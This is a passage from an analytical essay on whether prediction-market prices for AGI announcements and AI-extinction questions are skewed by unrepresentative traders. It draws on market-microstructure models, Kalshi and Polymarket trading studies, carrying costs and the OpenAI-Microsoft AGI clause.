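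Play-money markets have the same problem. In *AI Doom Markets*, a reader of Kendiukhov noted that YES holders in many of these Manifold markets could never benefit from being right, and called the markets "mana-weighted polls". A YES bet still ties up mana, Manifold's play money, unless Manifold lends it back. One variant listed on Manifold asks about extinction by 2030 but is set to be cancelled in 2027, so the result can't reward or punish either side.

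Kendiukhov also wrote questions that can settle while people are still alive. One is whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50 percent sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. A believer could win money betting on that question, but it measures Yudkowsky's opinion and his willingness to state it, not the risk.

Metaculus has a similar weakness, because nobody receives a score after an extinction. Under the simple logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and enters p can therefore expect

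(1 − q) × ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p is zero. If she believes 30 percent and enters it, her expected score is −0.25, while entering zero would guarantee a score of 0. An honest forecast of extinction depends on her caring more about the truth than about her ranking.

### What the users of forecasting sites believe about AI

The best available evidence on Manifold's users is a volunteer survey of about 150 people. It is undated, but some answers mention ChatGPT, so it can't be older than late 2022. One open question asked about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Answers ranged from "Irrelevant problem" to near-certainty that everyone will die. plasmabloggin, who ran the survey, concluded in *Survey Results Pt. 4* that most respondents took the problem seriously but disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were.

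Ten respondents gave a probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, ranging from 2 to 90 percent, with half below 20 percent. Their estimates cover different periods, and people who volunteer a number may hold stronger views than those who don't. The survey counts each person once, whereas a market price depends on how much each person trades. It therefore can't measure Manifold's selection gap, the difference between its money-weighted traders and a reference population.

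The survey does show the influence of rationalism, a movement centred on the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, 129 of 153 respondents chose the answer popular on LessWrong, while professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. Nine respondents expected an advanced technology or a superintelligence to resurrect them after death. In a separate discussion on Manifold, one user suggested that the site had so many AI questions because many early members had come from LessWrong and Yudkowsky was active on Manifold.

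Less is known about Metaculus. christian, who works there, announced its first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share what it learned, but no results on users' AI views seem to have been published. The site's financial links to effective altruism are clearer, as it had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy by August 2022. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the movement's total spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. But funding doesn't show what the forecasters think. Neither does a shared community, since the people who offered to bet against Colbourn were mostly writing on an effective altruist forum.

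No published survey appears to cover the AI views of Kalshi or Polymarket traders, and it would be a mistake to substitute the views of Manifold traders. In *p(doom)*, Knuppel describes rationalists as early champions of prediction markets, but the market maker he interviewed was a young man who had come from cryptocurrency futures, ran a four-person trading firm and said his motive was money. He told Knuppel that Silicon Valley disgusted him. Knuppel paraphrases his interviews, and one trader can't represent a platform, but a shared enthusiasm for prediction markets clearly doesn't imply a shared view of AI.

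### People whose income depends on AI

Employees of AI companies might buy YES because they are optimistic about their work, or NO to hedge the stake they already have in its success. The closest evidence on optimism is *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), in which Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets improved on expert forecasts at all three firms, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25 percent. The most notable bias was at Google, where prices were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. This bias generally shrank over time, and experienced traders with good records bet against it.

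If AI workers have the same bias, they should tend to overpay for YES contracts on AGI announcements and NO contracts on disasters. But only Google employees traded in Google's markets, while anyone on Kalshi can bet against an over-optimistic engineer. Google's traders were also competing for prizes too small to protect anyone against losing a job, so the study provides little evidence about how employees would trade when they could use a market as insurance.

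An engineer at an AI company might expect her stock to be worth $100,000 less if OpenAI has not announced AGI by 2030, because that would probably mean the boom had faded. She could offset this by buying 100,000 NO shares. At the 57 cents quoted for Kalshi's contract, they would cost $57,000, if she could find enough sellers, and the position would be larger than the contract's entire open interest in June. She would lose on both her stock and the NO shares if OpenAI made the announcement but her own employer failed. Selling some of her stock, if the company allows it, would be simpler.

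Employers may also prevent insiders from trading. The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. The market getting attention at the time was about OpenAI's latest model, and it drew nearly $10 million in bets in a week. An employee who knows a release date has much more to gain in that market than in a contract on 2030, so insiders may have little influence on the longer contracts even if they trade.

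A bet on an AI market crash would be a closer hedge for the engineer. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against AI companies and thinks a crash is likely by 2029, has bet on one with the trader Marcus Abramovitch. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen treats the bet as a hedge and would use his winnings to fund resistance to the weakened companies. Abramovitch is betting for profit. An AI worker who wanted protection would also bet on a crash, but would hope that it didn't happen.

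People who fear losing their jobs to AI have the opposite reason to trade. A translator might buy YES on an AGI announcement to have some money if her work disappears, even at a price she thinks is slightly too high. But if her work disappeared without an announcement, she would lose her stake as well. No trading data show how many people hedge in either direction. Brundage, at least, kept betting on rapid progress after he left OpenAI.

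## When does a one-sided crowd move the price?

A contract can attract far more believers than sceptics and still trade at a reasonable price. The price depends on how much money each side stakes, how far apart their estimates are, and whether anyone with enough capital finds it worthwhile to bet against the majority.

### What a price averages

How well a price reflects traders' opinions depends on how much of their money they bet. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers the extreme case, in which traders have fixed budgets and care only about their average winnings, so each spends everything on whichever share looks underpriced. If YES costs 45 cents, someone who puts the probability at 46 percent buys as many YES shares as someone with the same budget who is certain.

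Suppose the traders have equal budgets and a fraction F of them think YES is worth more than its price p. If all the budgets add up to 1 dollar, these traders can buy F/p YES shares, and the others can buy (1 − F)/(1 − p) NO shares. Each YES share needs a matching NO share, so

F / p = (1 − F) / (1 − p),

which is true only if F equals p. At a price of 45 cents, 45 percent of the traders put the probability above 45 percent and 55 percent put it below.

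The price gives no other information about their beliefs. The average estimate is lowest, at p² or about 20 percent, if the YES buyers put the probability barely above 45 percent and the NO buyers think the event is impossible. It is highest, at p + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p² or about 70 percent, if the YES buyers are certain the event will happen and the NO buyers put the probability just below 45 percent. The same AGI price could therefore come from a crowd that on average doubts an announcement or from one that expects it.

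The range is narrower for prices near $0 or $1. At 12 cents, roughly the June price of Polymarket's 2026 contract, the average estimate could be anywhere from 1 to 23 percent. If people with different beliefs also have different budgets, the range applies to the average weighted by budget, not the average across people. Manski also shows that traders can learn from the price without changing it, as long as nobody switches between YES and NO. For example, a sceptic who raises her estimate from 10 to 30 percent after seeing a price of 45 cents still buys NO.

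In an earlier draft, Manski (2004) concluded that asking informed people for their probabilities may work better than inferring them from prices. Unlike a price, a survey can also show how much people disagree.

Few people would stake everything on a difference of one percentage point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, consider more cautious traders, for whom an extra dollar matters less as they get richer. In their simplest model, which uses logarithmic utility, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q buys

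w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

A trader buys YES shares if her estimate of the probability is above the price, and NO shares if it is below. With $1,000 and YES at 45 cents, she buys about 40 shares for $18 if her estimate is 46 percent, and about 606 shares for $273 if it is 60 percent. Because purchases grow in proportion to the disagreement, buying and selling balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) also argues that caution largely resolves Manski's puzzle.

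Wolfers and Zitzewitz also modeled traders with other degrees of caution. When beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average belief. The gap grew when traders disagreed more or the price was close to $0 or $1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz use the 2004 American presidential election as a real-world example. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62 percent of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Under every set of assumptions they tried, these two figures implied that the average belief in a Bush win was close to 55 percent. This gives some reassurance that the price of an AGI contract near 50 cents is close to the average belief, but much less for a contract at 12 cents.

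They also warn that the price may stray further from the average when beliefs fall into two distant camps. That could easily happen with AI, since the ten Manifold users who volunteered a probability of catastrophe gave estimates from 2 to 90 percent. The model also leaves out hedging, because it assumes that the event affects a trader's wealth only through her bet, but an AGI announcement could also affect the value of an engineer's shares or a translator's income.

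### From a skewed crowd to a distorted price

A price that accurately averages its traders' beliefs can still mislead if those traders are unrepresentative. Crane and Strumpf (2026) model this problem for elections in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They too treat the price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars behind each belief, and compare it with the average that a representative group would produce.

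With only two types of trader, their result reduces to

distortion = (believers' share of the dollars − their share of the reference population) × (believers' estimate − sceptics' estimate).

The first bracket is the selection gap, and the second measures how strongly belief depends on type. Take an invented AGI contract in which believers hold 70 percent of the dollars but make up 50 percent of the reference population. Believers put the probability at 60 percent and sceptics at 10 percent. The price is

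0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 cents,

while a representative crowd would have produced 35 cents. The distortion is 0.2 × 50, or 10 points.

If either bracket is zero, there is no distortion. Believers could hold 90 percent of the dollars without affecting the price if they gave the same probability as everyone else. The number of traders on each side doesn't matter. Suppose 300 believers have $10 each and four sceptics have $1,000 each. The sceptics hold 57 percent of the money, so the price is about 31 cents, lower than a representative crowd's price even though nearly all the traders are believers.

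Bolder betting could make the distortion larger. If the traders in the original example had the same beliefs and budgets but bet like those in Manski's model, the price would be 60 cents instead of 45. Believers would want to spend all their money on YES at any price below 60 cents, and the sceptics wouldn't have enough money to take the other side. AGI contracts may be especially prone to this because their traders' beliefs are so far apart.

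A price can also be right even when it differs from the reference population's average. If the true probability in the invented example is 45 percent, the surplus of believers has made the price more accurate. For Crane and Strumpf, the electorate is the obvious reference population, and they can check prices against the election result. For AI, the reference population could be the public, AI researchers or professional forecasters, and the selection gap will depend on which is chosen.

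### The marginal trader

Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues proposed the marginal-trader hypothesis in 1992 to explain how a skewed crowd can produce a good price. As Crane and Strumpf describe it, the average participant has familiar biases, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. Forsythe's group had studied the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange whose 1988 election market was open only to members of the University of Iowa. Gruca and Rietz similarly found that prices in Iowa's 2020 presidential market appeared efficient, although traders often seemed to behave irrationally.

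Marginal traders need money as well as good judgement to move the price. Suppose a crowd has $10,000 and believes the probability is 45 percent, while one well-informed trader believes it is 35 percent. If they all bet like Wolfers and Zitzewitz's cautious traders, the price is 36 cents when she has $90,000 and 44 cents when she has $1,000. Siemroth gives another reason to expect better forecasts where traders invest more, because they then have more incentive to gather information.

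Wolfers and Zitzewitz also describe a market where everyone trades for entertainment. The price can still be right if people just want to bet at the lowest cost, because they will take whichever side is cheaper. But if more of them prefer one side, as baseball fans might prefer the Boston Red Sox, the imbalance has to be offset by bargain hunters who don't care which side they take or by traders looking for profit. An AGI contract popular with enthusiasts would need such people too.

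### What Kalshi's election traders did

Crane and Strumpf looked for marginal traders in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, which opened a month before the vote. Kalshi supplied the trading records with names removed. It has a commercial interest in showing its prices are unbiased, and it doesn't publish the account records outsiders would need to check the results.

The traders differed from the electorate. About 86 percent were men and just over half were under 30. Crane and Strumpf estimated their politics from the 2024 vote in their home zip codes. The average zip code voted 49 percent Republican when weighted by residents but 28 percent Republican when weighted by Kalshi volume, a selection gap of almost 22 points towards the Democrats. Yet 60 percent of the volume backed Republicans, and Kalshi's price favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris.

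Casual and heavy traders behaved very differently. The table groups traders by how many trades they made and shows which candidate they backed in the two main presidential contracts.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Money on Trump | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
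| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

People who traded once put 73 percent of their money on Harris. This looks like expressive betting, although one-time traders in Republican areas also favoured her. Her contracts were cheaper, at around 40 cents, so many may just have wanted a larger payout. Crane and Strumpf accept that they can't separate the two motives, but either way these users accounted for a thousandth of the volume.

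Local politics predicted how casual traders bet. Among people with ten or fewer trades, the share of money bet on Republicans was about 5 points higher in zip codes that were 10 points more Republican. The difference was 3 points among those with 11 to 100 trades. Among those with more than 100, who made up 93 percent of the volume, it was 0.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

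That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link. The upper end of its confidence interval is 2.4 points for each 10-point difference between zip codes, so with a selection gap of about 22 points, local politics could have shifted the heavy traders' money by around 5 points from one party to the other.

Market makers also account for much of the result. Crane and Strumpf call a trader two-sided if at least 10 percent of the money she put into the main contracts went against her larger position. Among people with more than 100 trades, two-sided traders supplied four-fifths of the volume, and their positions had no link to local politics. But the heavy traders who stuck to one side had a partisan gap of about 5 points, or 20 points between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic zip codes.

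A market maker's lack of political bias does not by itself correct a price, because she adjusts her quotes in response to her customers' orders. On Kalshi, she could also compare her quotes with prices for the same election at Polymarket, the British exchange Betfair and the bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that their data can't show where the price originated. Market makers in an AGI contract have few other prices to consult, and those come from equally thin markets.

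The heavy traders paid roughly fair prices. People with more than 5,000 trades paid prices that implied a 51.8 percent chance of winning, and their positions won 50.8 percent of the time. One-time traders paid prices that implied a 43.8 percent chance and won 27.5 percent of the time. Much of the one-time traders' loss was due to which candidate won. The result mattered less to the heaviest traders because they had bought enough of both sides.

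Kalshi was also more accurate than the poll-based models in the final month. Crane and Strumpf measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Kalshi scored 0.185 in the national race, and the three models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

This comparison depends heavily on a single election. Because Trump won, forecasters who consistently gave him a higher chance scored better, whether or not that chance was reasonable beforehand. Polymarket, which priced him highest, had the best score, 0.166. One trader there had built a Trump position reported at more than $30 million. Kalshi's results in the seven battleground states provide less evidence than seven independent results would, because the same national swing affected all of them.

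Crane and Strumpf call their work the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market. It shows that an unrepresentative crowd need not bias a price when heavy traders dominate. The finding applies to AGI contracts only if heavy traders also dominate those markets.

### Where the money was missing

Two other markets show what can happen when less money is available to correct the price. PredictIt, an academic exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, so heavy traders could not supply most of the volume as they did on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf had party registrations for some of the 962 people who traded its contract on Trump and Hillary Clinton. Registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump, compared with 36 percent for registered Democrats. That 22-point gap is several times the size of the gaps they inferred from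 zip codes for Kalshi's casual traders.

The comparison includes only 178 Democrats and 61 Republicans, and three-quarters of the traders were registered with neither party. Clinton donors bought more Trump shares than otherwise similar traders. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as hedging, since the shares would give a Clinton supporter some consolation if Trump won. A person who fears AGI might buy YES for the same reason.

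PredictIt's limit may also have hurt its prices in 2024. Over the last month its average probability for Trump was 53 percent, between the models' 50 to 51 and the 57 to 60 on exchanges without such a limit. Its Brier score of 0.219 also fell between theirs. AGI contracts have no comparable limit in practice, because a few hundred dollars can already move the price. A determined believer or sceptic could therefore dominate an AGI contract, which nobody could do on PredictIt.

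The closest comparison in size is Kalshi's contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives. They opened six days before the election and drew $236,000 in total, just under $10,000 per race. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.192 in these races, clearly better than Kalshi's 0.241, and Kalshi was more accurate in only four. A trader who bet on the model's probabilities would have earned 58 cents for every dollar staked. The model was also more accurate than Kalshi on which party would control the House, a single contract that drew $424,000.

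Crane and Strumpf caution that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from a bad week. The results are still evidence against assuming that small markets are as accurate as large ones on the same exchange. Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract had drawn more trading than an average House race by June, but it took seven months to do so. Traders in the House contracts could also expect their money back within weeks, so if those prices went uncorrected, traders had even less reason to correct the price of the AGI contract.

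### Skilled accounts and large buyers

Researchers can search more broadly for marginal traders using Polymarket's public records. *Prediction Market Accuracy*, a 2026 working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung of London Business School and Yale, covers $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers found that about 3 percent of traders account for most price discovery, the process by which new information reaches the price.

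Stephanie explains in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* that the researchers kept each account's trades but randomly changed their buy and sell directions 10,000 times. An account counts as a skilled winner if its real results beat nearly all the random versions. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) gives the cut-off as 5 percent and the share of skilled winners as 3.14 percent. Another 29 percent of accounts made money without passing the test.

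The 3.14 percent figure is weak evidence of skill on its own, since up to 5 percent of people trading at random could pass such a test by luck. The better evidence is that skill persists. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44 percent of the skilled traders were still skilled on data the researchers had not used to select them. By contrast, about 60 percent of the lucky winners lost money on a different sample of events. Only 12 percent of the top earners were in the skilled group, so a list of Polymarket's most profitable wallets would be a poor guide to who makes its prices accurate.

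Skill of this kind may not carry over to AGI markets. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* notes that the skilled group could include a bettor who reacts quickly to basketball injuries, a hurricane modeller or an official with classified information. None of them has an obvious advantage in judging what OpenAI will announce by 2030. A trader who has that advantage can't build a record on such contracts until they settle, although the test can also detect success at trading short-term price movements.

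According to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the same researchers found that prediction markets correctly forecast 78 percent of company earnings outcomes, compared with 62 percent for Wall Street analysts. But those forecasts were made one day before the announcement, when traders had almost no time to wait and much of the relevant information already existed.

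Larger stakes might still make traders less partisan. In *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026) examined Polymarket wallets that bought YES shares in either Harris or Trump, but not both, in September 2024. They compared the 5 percent of purchasers who spent the most (at least $2,788) with the 5 percent who spent the least (at most $1.09). They recorded how these wallets divided their other trading in October among subjects such as sports, politics and cryptocurrency.

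Harris and Trump buyers who had spent a lot chose more similar subjects than those who had spent little. On a scale from 0 (identical division of money) to 1 (no overlap), the two sides differed by 0.07 among large buyers and 0.28 among small ones. The large buyers were closer on all six measures. After correction for making six comparisons, this result was not statistically significant on the two measures that weight trading by dollar amount, which are more relevant here because prices depend on dollars. It remained significant on the other four.

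Even a significant result on those two measures would show little about bias, because Hosseinzadeh and colleagues measured which subjects people traded, not how well they judged them. They also chose the large buyers because some had backed only Harris and others only Trump, so these buyers still disagreed about the election. Similarly, a wealthy AGI believer and a wealthy sceptic might both trade football and bitcoin and still disagree about AGI.

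### When the heavy trader has a side

A large trader can also cause the imbalance. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed two years of trading by 6,300 accounts in a 2012 American presidential election contract on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. According to an abstract of an earlier version, republished by beSpacific, most traders who bet on a candidate stuck with that candidate.

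One Intrade account made about a third of all bets on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of his losing campaign against Barack Obama, according to Daily Kos' *Rigging The Intrade Market For Romney Last Year*, a second-hand summary of research by Rothschild and Sethi. In a 2015 version of their paper, they describe a sustained and "modestly successful" attempt at manipulation by a well-funded trader. They also found widespread wishful thinking, but the market's forecasts were still accurate.

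This trader faced thousands of others, many of them willing to sell, and could keep the price up only by continuing to buy. The same campaign in an AGI contract would cost far less and meet fewer sellers. It may also give a manipulator more influence for the money, because commentators can quote an AGI price for months without a result that could show it was wrong.

A large one-sided position does not prove manipulation, however. Crane and Strumpf recount that Sethi suspected manipulation was behind Trump's high price on Polymarket in October 2024, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later when the trader's identity and motive were known. While that trader was building his position, Trump's price averaged 2.4 points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, and other investors did not fully close the gap despite billions of dollars of trading. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the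 gap he caused.

### How far AGI contracts meet these conditions

A trader's forecast depends more directly on his type in AGI contracts than in election markets. A Democrat can want Harris to win and still expect Trump to, so she may bet on Trump to make money. A committed AGI believer who wants to make money has no reason to bet like a sceptic, because he thinks YES is the profitable side. The traders Crane and Strumpf studied could be partisan without making biased forecasts, but committed believers and sceptics trade on their disagreement about AGI.

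Announcement contracts weaken this dependence somewhat, because believers can sensibly buy NO and sceptics can sensibly buy YES. If such traders narrowed the gap between the two sides' estimates from 50 points to 20 in the invented example, the distortion would fall from 10 points to 4.

The selection gap is harder to judge, because nobody has measured how much of the money in these contracts belongs to each side. Polymarket's 2026 contract clearly lacks the kind of heavy trader that dominated Kalshi's election markets. It had recorded only 3,371 trades by June, so no wallet could have made 5,000 trades in it. Someone who trades heavily elsewhere could still take a position, though not necessarily because of a view on AGI.

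Settlement normally helps to correct a price by moving money from people who are wrong to people who are right. Imagine a believer who puts the chance of an announcement within any given year at 60 percent and a sceptic who puts it at 10 percent, each with $1,000. If they bet on a new one-year contract like Wolfers and Zitzewitz's traders, the price is 35 cents and the believer stakes $385. If no announcement comes, the sceptic wins that $385. Even if neither changes their mind, the next contract trades at 25 cents because the sceptic now has more money, and the one after that trades at 18 cents if the believer loses again.

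A single contract that runs until the end of 2029 pays out only after an announcement or at the deadline, so the price can stay where it is for years. The shorter OpenAI contracts allow some correction, and people who held YES in the two that expired in 2025 lost their stakes. But settlement will remove large, persistent losers from the market much faster than hobbyists, who can replace a few lost dollars from their next pay cheque.

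Some traders have enough money to correct the price, but tying it up for years costs them the interest they could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example, the trader with $90,000 brought the price of YES down from 45 to 36 cents. At that price she would hold about 3,900 NO shares, bought for $2,500, and expect to make only $39 on them. The same money would earn about $370 over three and a half years at 4 percent a year. Once she counts that lost interest, she won't buy NO unless YES is above about 43 cents, so most of the crowd's error would remain even though she is well informed and nine times as rich as everyone else combined.

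The price of a small AGI contract may therefore depend more on whether believers or sceptics have the one or two people willing to commit several thousand dollars until 2030 than on which group is larger.

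## Are AGI and AI-risk prices biased, and in which direction?

Prices are biased if they are too high or too low on average compared with the true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030, so the only ways to check the price are to compare it with other prices and forecasts and to wait for outcomes. Most of the available prices and forecasts are for different questions.

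### Which numbers can be compared

The table compares the announcement contracts with the nearest alternatives. Two of these alternatives are play-money questions about AI risk on Manifold. *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* counts only deaths within a period of under three months, and it seems to have had just seven traders. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves to the median answer in the next large survey of AI experts.

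The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Question | Price or forecast | Date | Source |
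|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" before 2027 | 15% | April 2026 | Solflare |
| Kalshi: the same before 2028 | 26% | April 2026 | Solflare |
| Kalshi: the same before 2030 | 44% | April 2026 | Solflare |
| Polymarket: OpenAI or its representative "announces that it has created" AGI by 31 December 2026 | 11.5 to 13 cents | June 2026 | Struct |
| Manifold: AGI arises before 2036 | About 50% | Around December 2025 | The Information |
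| Manifold: AI kills more than 5% of humans before 2030 | 5% | March 2025 | Manifold |
| Manifold: median expert puts "extremely bad" outcomes above 5% | 69% | May 2026 | Manifold |
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus: "first general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

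Only Kalshi's before-2027 contract and Polymarket's 2026 contract cover nearly the same question. Their prices agree after adjusting for the time left in 2026. If Kalshi's 15 cents dates from mid-April and the chance of an announcement is the same every month, the price should fall to about 13 cents by 18 May and 12 cents by 11 June. Polymarket's contract stood at 14 cents on 18 May and about 12 cents on 11 June. The two prices aren't independent, because traders on each site can see the other's price.

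Kalshi's three deadlines can also be compared with one another. The chance of an announcement during 2027, if none comes in 2026, is

(26 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 13 percent.

The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 together gives 24 percent, or about 13 percent a year. Traders therefore priced an announcement as no more likely in 2029 than in 2027, although many believers expect AI progress to speed up. They priced the rest of 2026 higher, at a yearly rate of about 20 percent. That may reflect a real expectation, or people buying cheap shares that pay out soon may have raised the price.

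Play-money traders appear more cautious than real-money traders, but the questions differ. If Manifold's even odds for 2036 reflect a constant yearly chance over ten years, they imply about a 24 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2029, well below Kalshi's 44 percent. A trader could consistently hold both views if she expects OpenAI to claim AGI before Manifold's users would accept that it exists. The 20-point gap could reflect that expectation, a difference between the two groups of traders, or both, and we can't tell from the prices how much each contributes.

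The gap between traders and experts is wider. The institute's panel gives a median chance of 80 percent that AGI will exist before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. Crudely combining the two medians gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a slightly better chance of announcing AGI by a deadline two decades earlier. Metaculus has forecasts for two definitions of general AI, one falling before 2030 and the other after, so changing the definition alone can move a forecast past the deadline.

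### What OpenAI gains by making the claim

A contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI depends partly on the company's reasons for using the term. Until April 2026, its agreement with Microsoft gave it a large financial incentive to do so. OpenAI owed Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and those payments would have stopped once it reached AGI under that agreement.

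Collecting that saving might have been difficult. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) repeats reports that a 2023 contract between the companies tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A press release alone would presumably not have met that test, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute one.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that the amendment removed the "until AGI" clause.

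The amendment removed OpenAI's financial reward for formally declaring AGI, which should lower the price of YES. But it also lets OpenAI's executives use the term without starting a dispute over billions of dollars, which makes a casual claim more likely. Such a claim is more likely to count under Polymarket's looser rule than under Kalshi's.

Prices seem to have kept changing with the passage of time, unaffected by the amendment. Either traders thought the two effects cancelled out, or too few of them were following the terms of the cloud-computing agreement to move prices.

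### What each explanation predicts

Several possible causes of bias would produce the same error in a price. The table shows which way each would move a price on its own.

| Explanation | AGI contract with YES well below 50 cents | AGI contract with YES well above 50 cents | Extinction contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers hold most of the money | Too high | Too high | Too high, if they buy to make a point |
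| Sceptics hold most of the money | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Carrying cost | Can stay too high | Can stay too low | Can stay too high |
| Longshot buying | Too high | Too low, because NO is the longshot | Too high |
| Payoff problem | No effect | No effect | Too low, because informed YES buyers stay away |

Three of the five explanations predict that a low-priced AGI contract will be overpriced, and all the real-money AGI prices from 2026 in the first table are below 50 cents. Even proof that a 12-cent share had been worth only 5 cents would not show that believers outnumbered sceptics, because a crowd with balanced opinions could produce the same error.

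An older price is more informative. In a comment posted by April 2025 under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*, a user quoted Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement at 65 percent. At that level, carrying cost and longshot buying should both have held the price down, so only an excess of believers would have made it too high. A year later, what appears to be the same contract was priced at 44 cents. If the yearly chance of an announcement had stayed constant, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price only to the mid-50s.

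That extra fall of about 10 points could have happened because believers had pushed the price up and later had less money in the market. It could also have happened because traders learned something in the meantime that made a formal announcement less likely. One contract over one year is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

Carrying cost shrinks as the deadline approaches, so time to settlement also helps separate the explanations. In June, with YES at 12 cents and less than seven months left, a trader who required a 4 percent annual return would have bought NO if she put the probability below about 10 percent. Carrying cost could therefore account for at most 2 of the 12 cents, or 5 for a fund that required 10 percent. Any larger error would have to come from believers or longshot buyers.

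The third test compares contracts that appeal to opposite camps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports the Polymarket odds, as of 10 October 2026, that the bubble would burst by the end of the year. AI sceptics would tend to buy YES on that contract and AGI believers would tend to buy NO. Longshot buyers would make both this contract and a low-priced AGI contract too expensive, whereas AGI believers would make the AGI contract too expensive and the bubble contract too cheap.

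Carrying cost hardly matters for the bubble contract, because at 4 percent a year it widens the no-trade band by less than a cent over the remaining 12 weeks. 24/7 Wall St. treats the price as credible because traders have real money at risk. That money doesn't show whether a single 6 percent forecast is right, but a researcher could learn a good deal about the crowd from a hundred cheap contracts of each kind.

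### The contracts that settled in 2025

Two AGI contracts already have results. Everyone who held YES to the end in Polymarket's two 2025 contracts lost the whole stake, so the average price shows how much was lost per share:

average YES price = dollars spent on YES / YES shares bought.

The same calculation can be done on a small scale with the closing trades at Struct. In the last 25 entries for the June contract, buyers paid about $6.44 for 2,480 YES shares, an average of 0.26 cents each. Late buyers in the December contract spent another 60 cents or so, bringing the total loss to about $7.

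Earlier buyers must have lost far more. One wallet in the December log sold 5,923 YES shares for $5.92. If its owner had paid 5 cents a share months before, they would have lost about $290, roughly forty times as much as all the buyers in the two closing logs combined.

A researcher could use Qin and Yang's archive to calculate the average price over each contract's whole life. Nobody appears to have published this figure, and simply averaging across all shares traded would be misleading. If people bought 10,000 YES shares at 8 cents in spring and another 10,000 at 0.1 cents in the last week, the average would be about 4 cents, even though nobody traded at that price. A fairer test would record the price at fixed times before the deadline, such as six months, three months and one month.

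Even a perfect price history would reveal little about bias, because the two contracts amount to little more than one result. Both settled on the fact that OpenAI had made no qualifying announcement by 31 December. Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI will add more deadlines but few independent events.

Consider a contract that trades at 12 cents. If the price is fair, it settles NO 88 percent of the time. If the true probability is only 5 percent, it settles NO 95 percent of the time. Seeing one NO therefore favours the second possibility by

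0.95 / 0.88 = 1.08,

which is barely any evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would now give a 52 percent chance that the contract had been overpriced.

If 12 cents were a fair price, 24 independent contracts would all have to settle NO before the chance of such a run fell below 5 percent. Detecting a true rate of 5 percent when a few contracts do settle YES would take closer to 90. No exchange can list that many independent questions on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, so evidence of bias has to come from larger groups of similar contracts, such as the technology longshots that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied.

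### The contracts that end in December 2026

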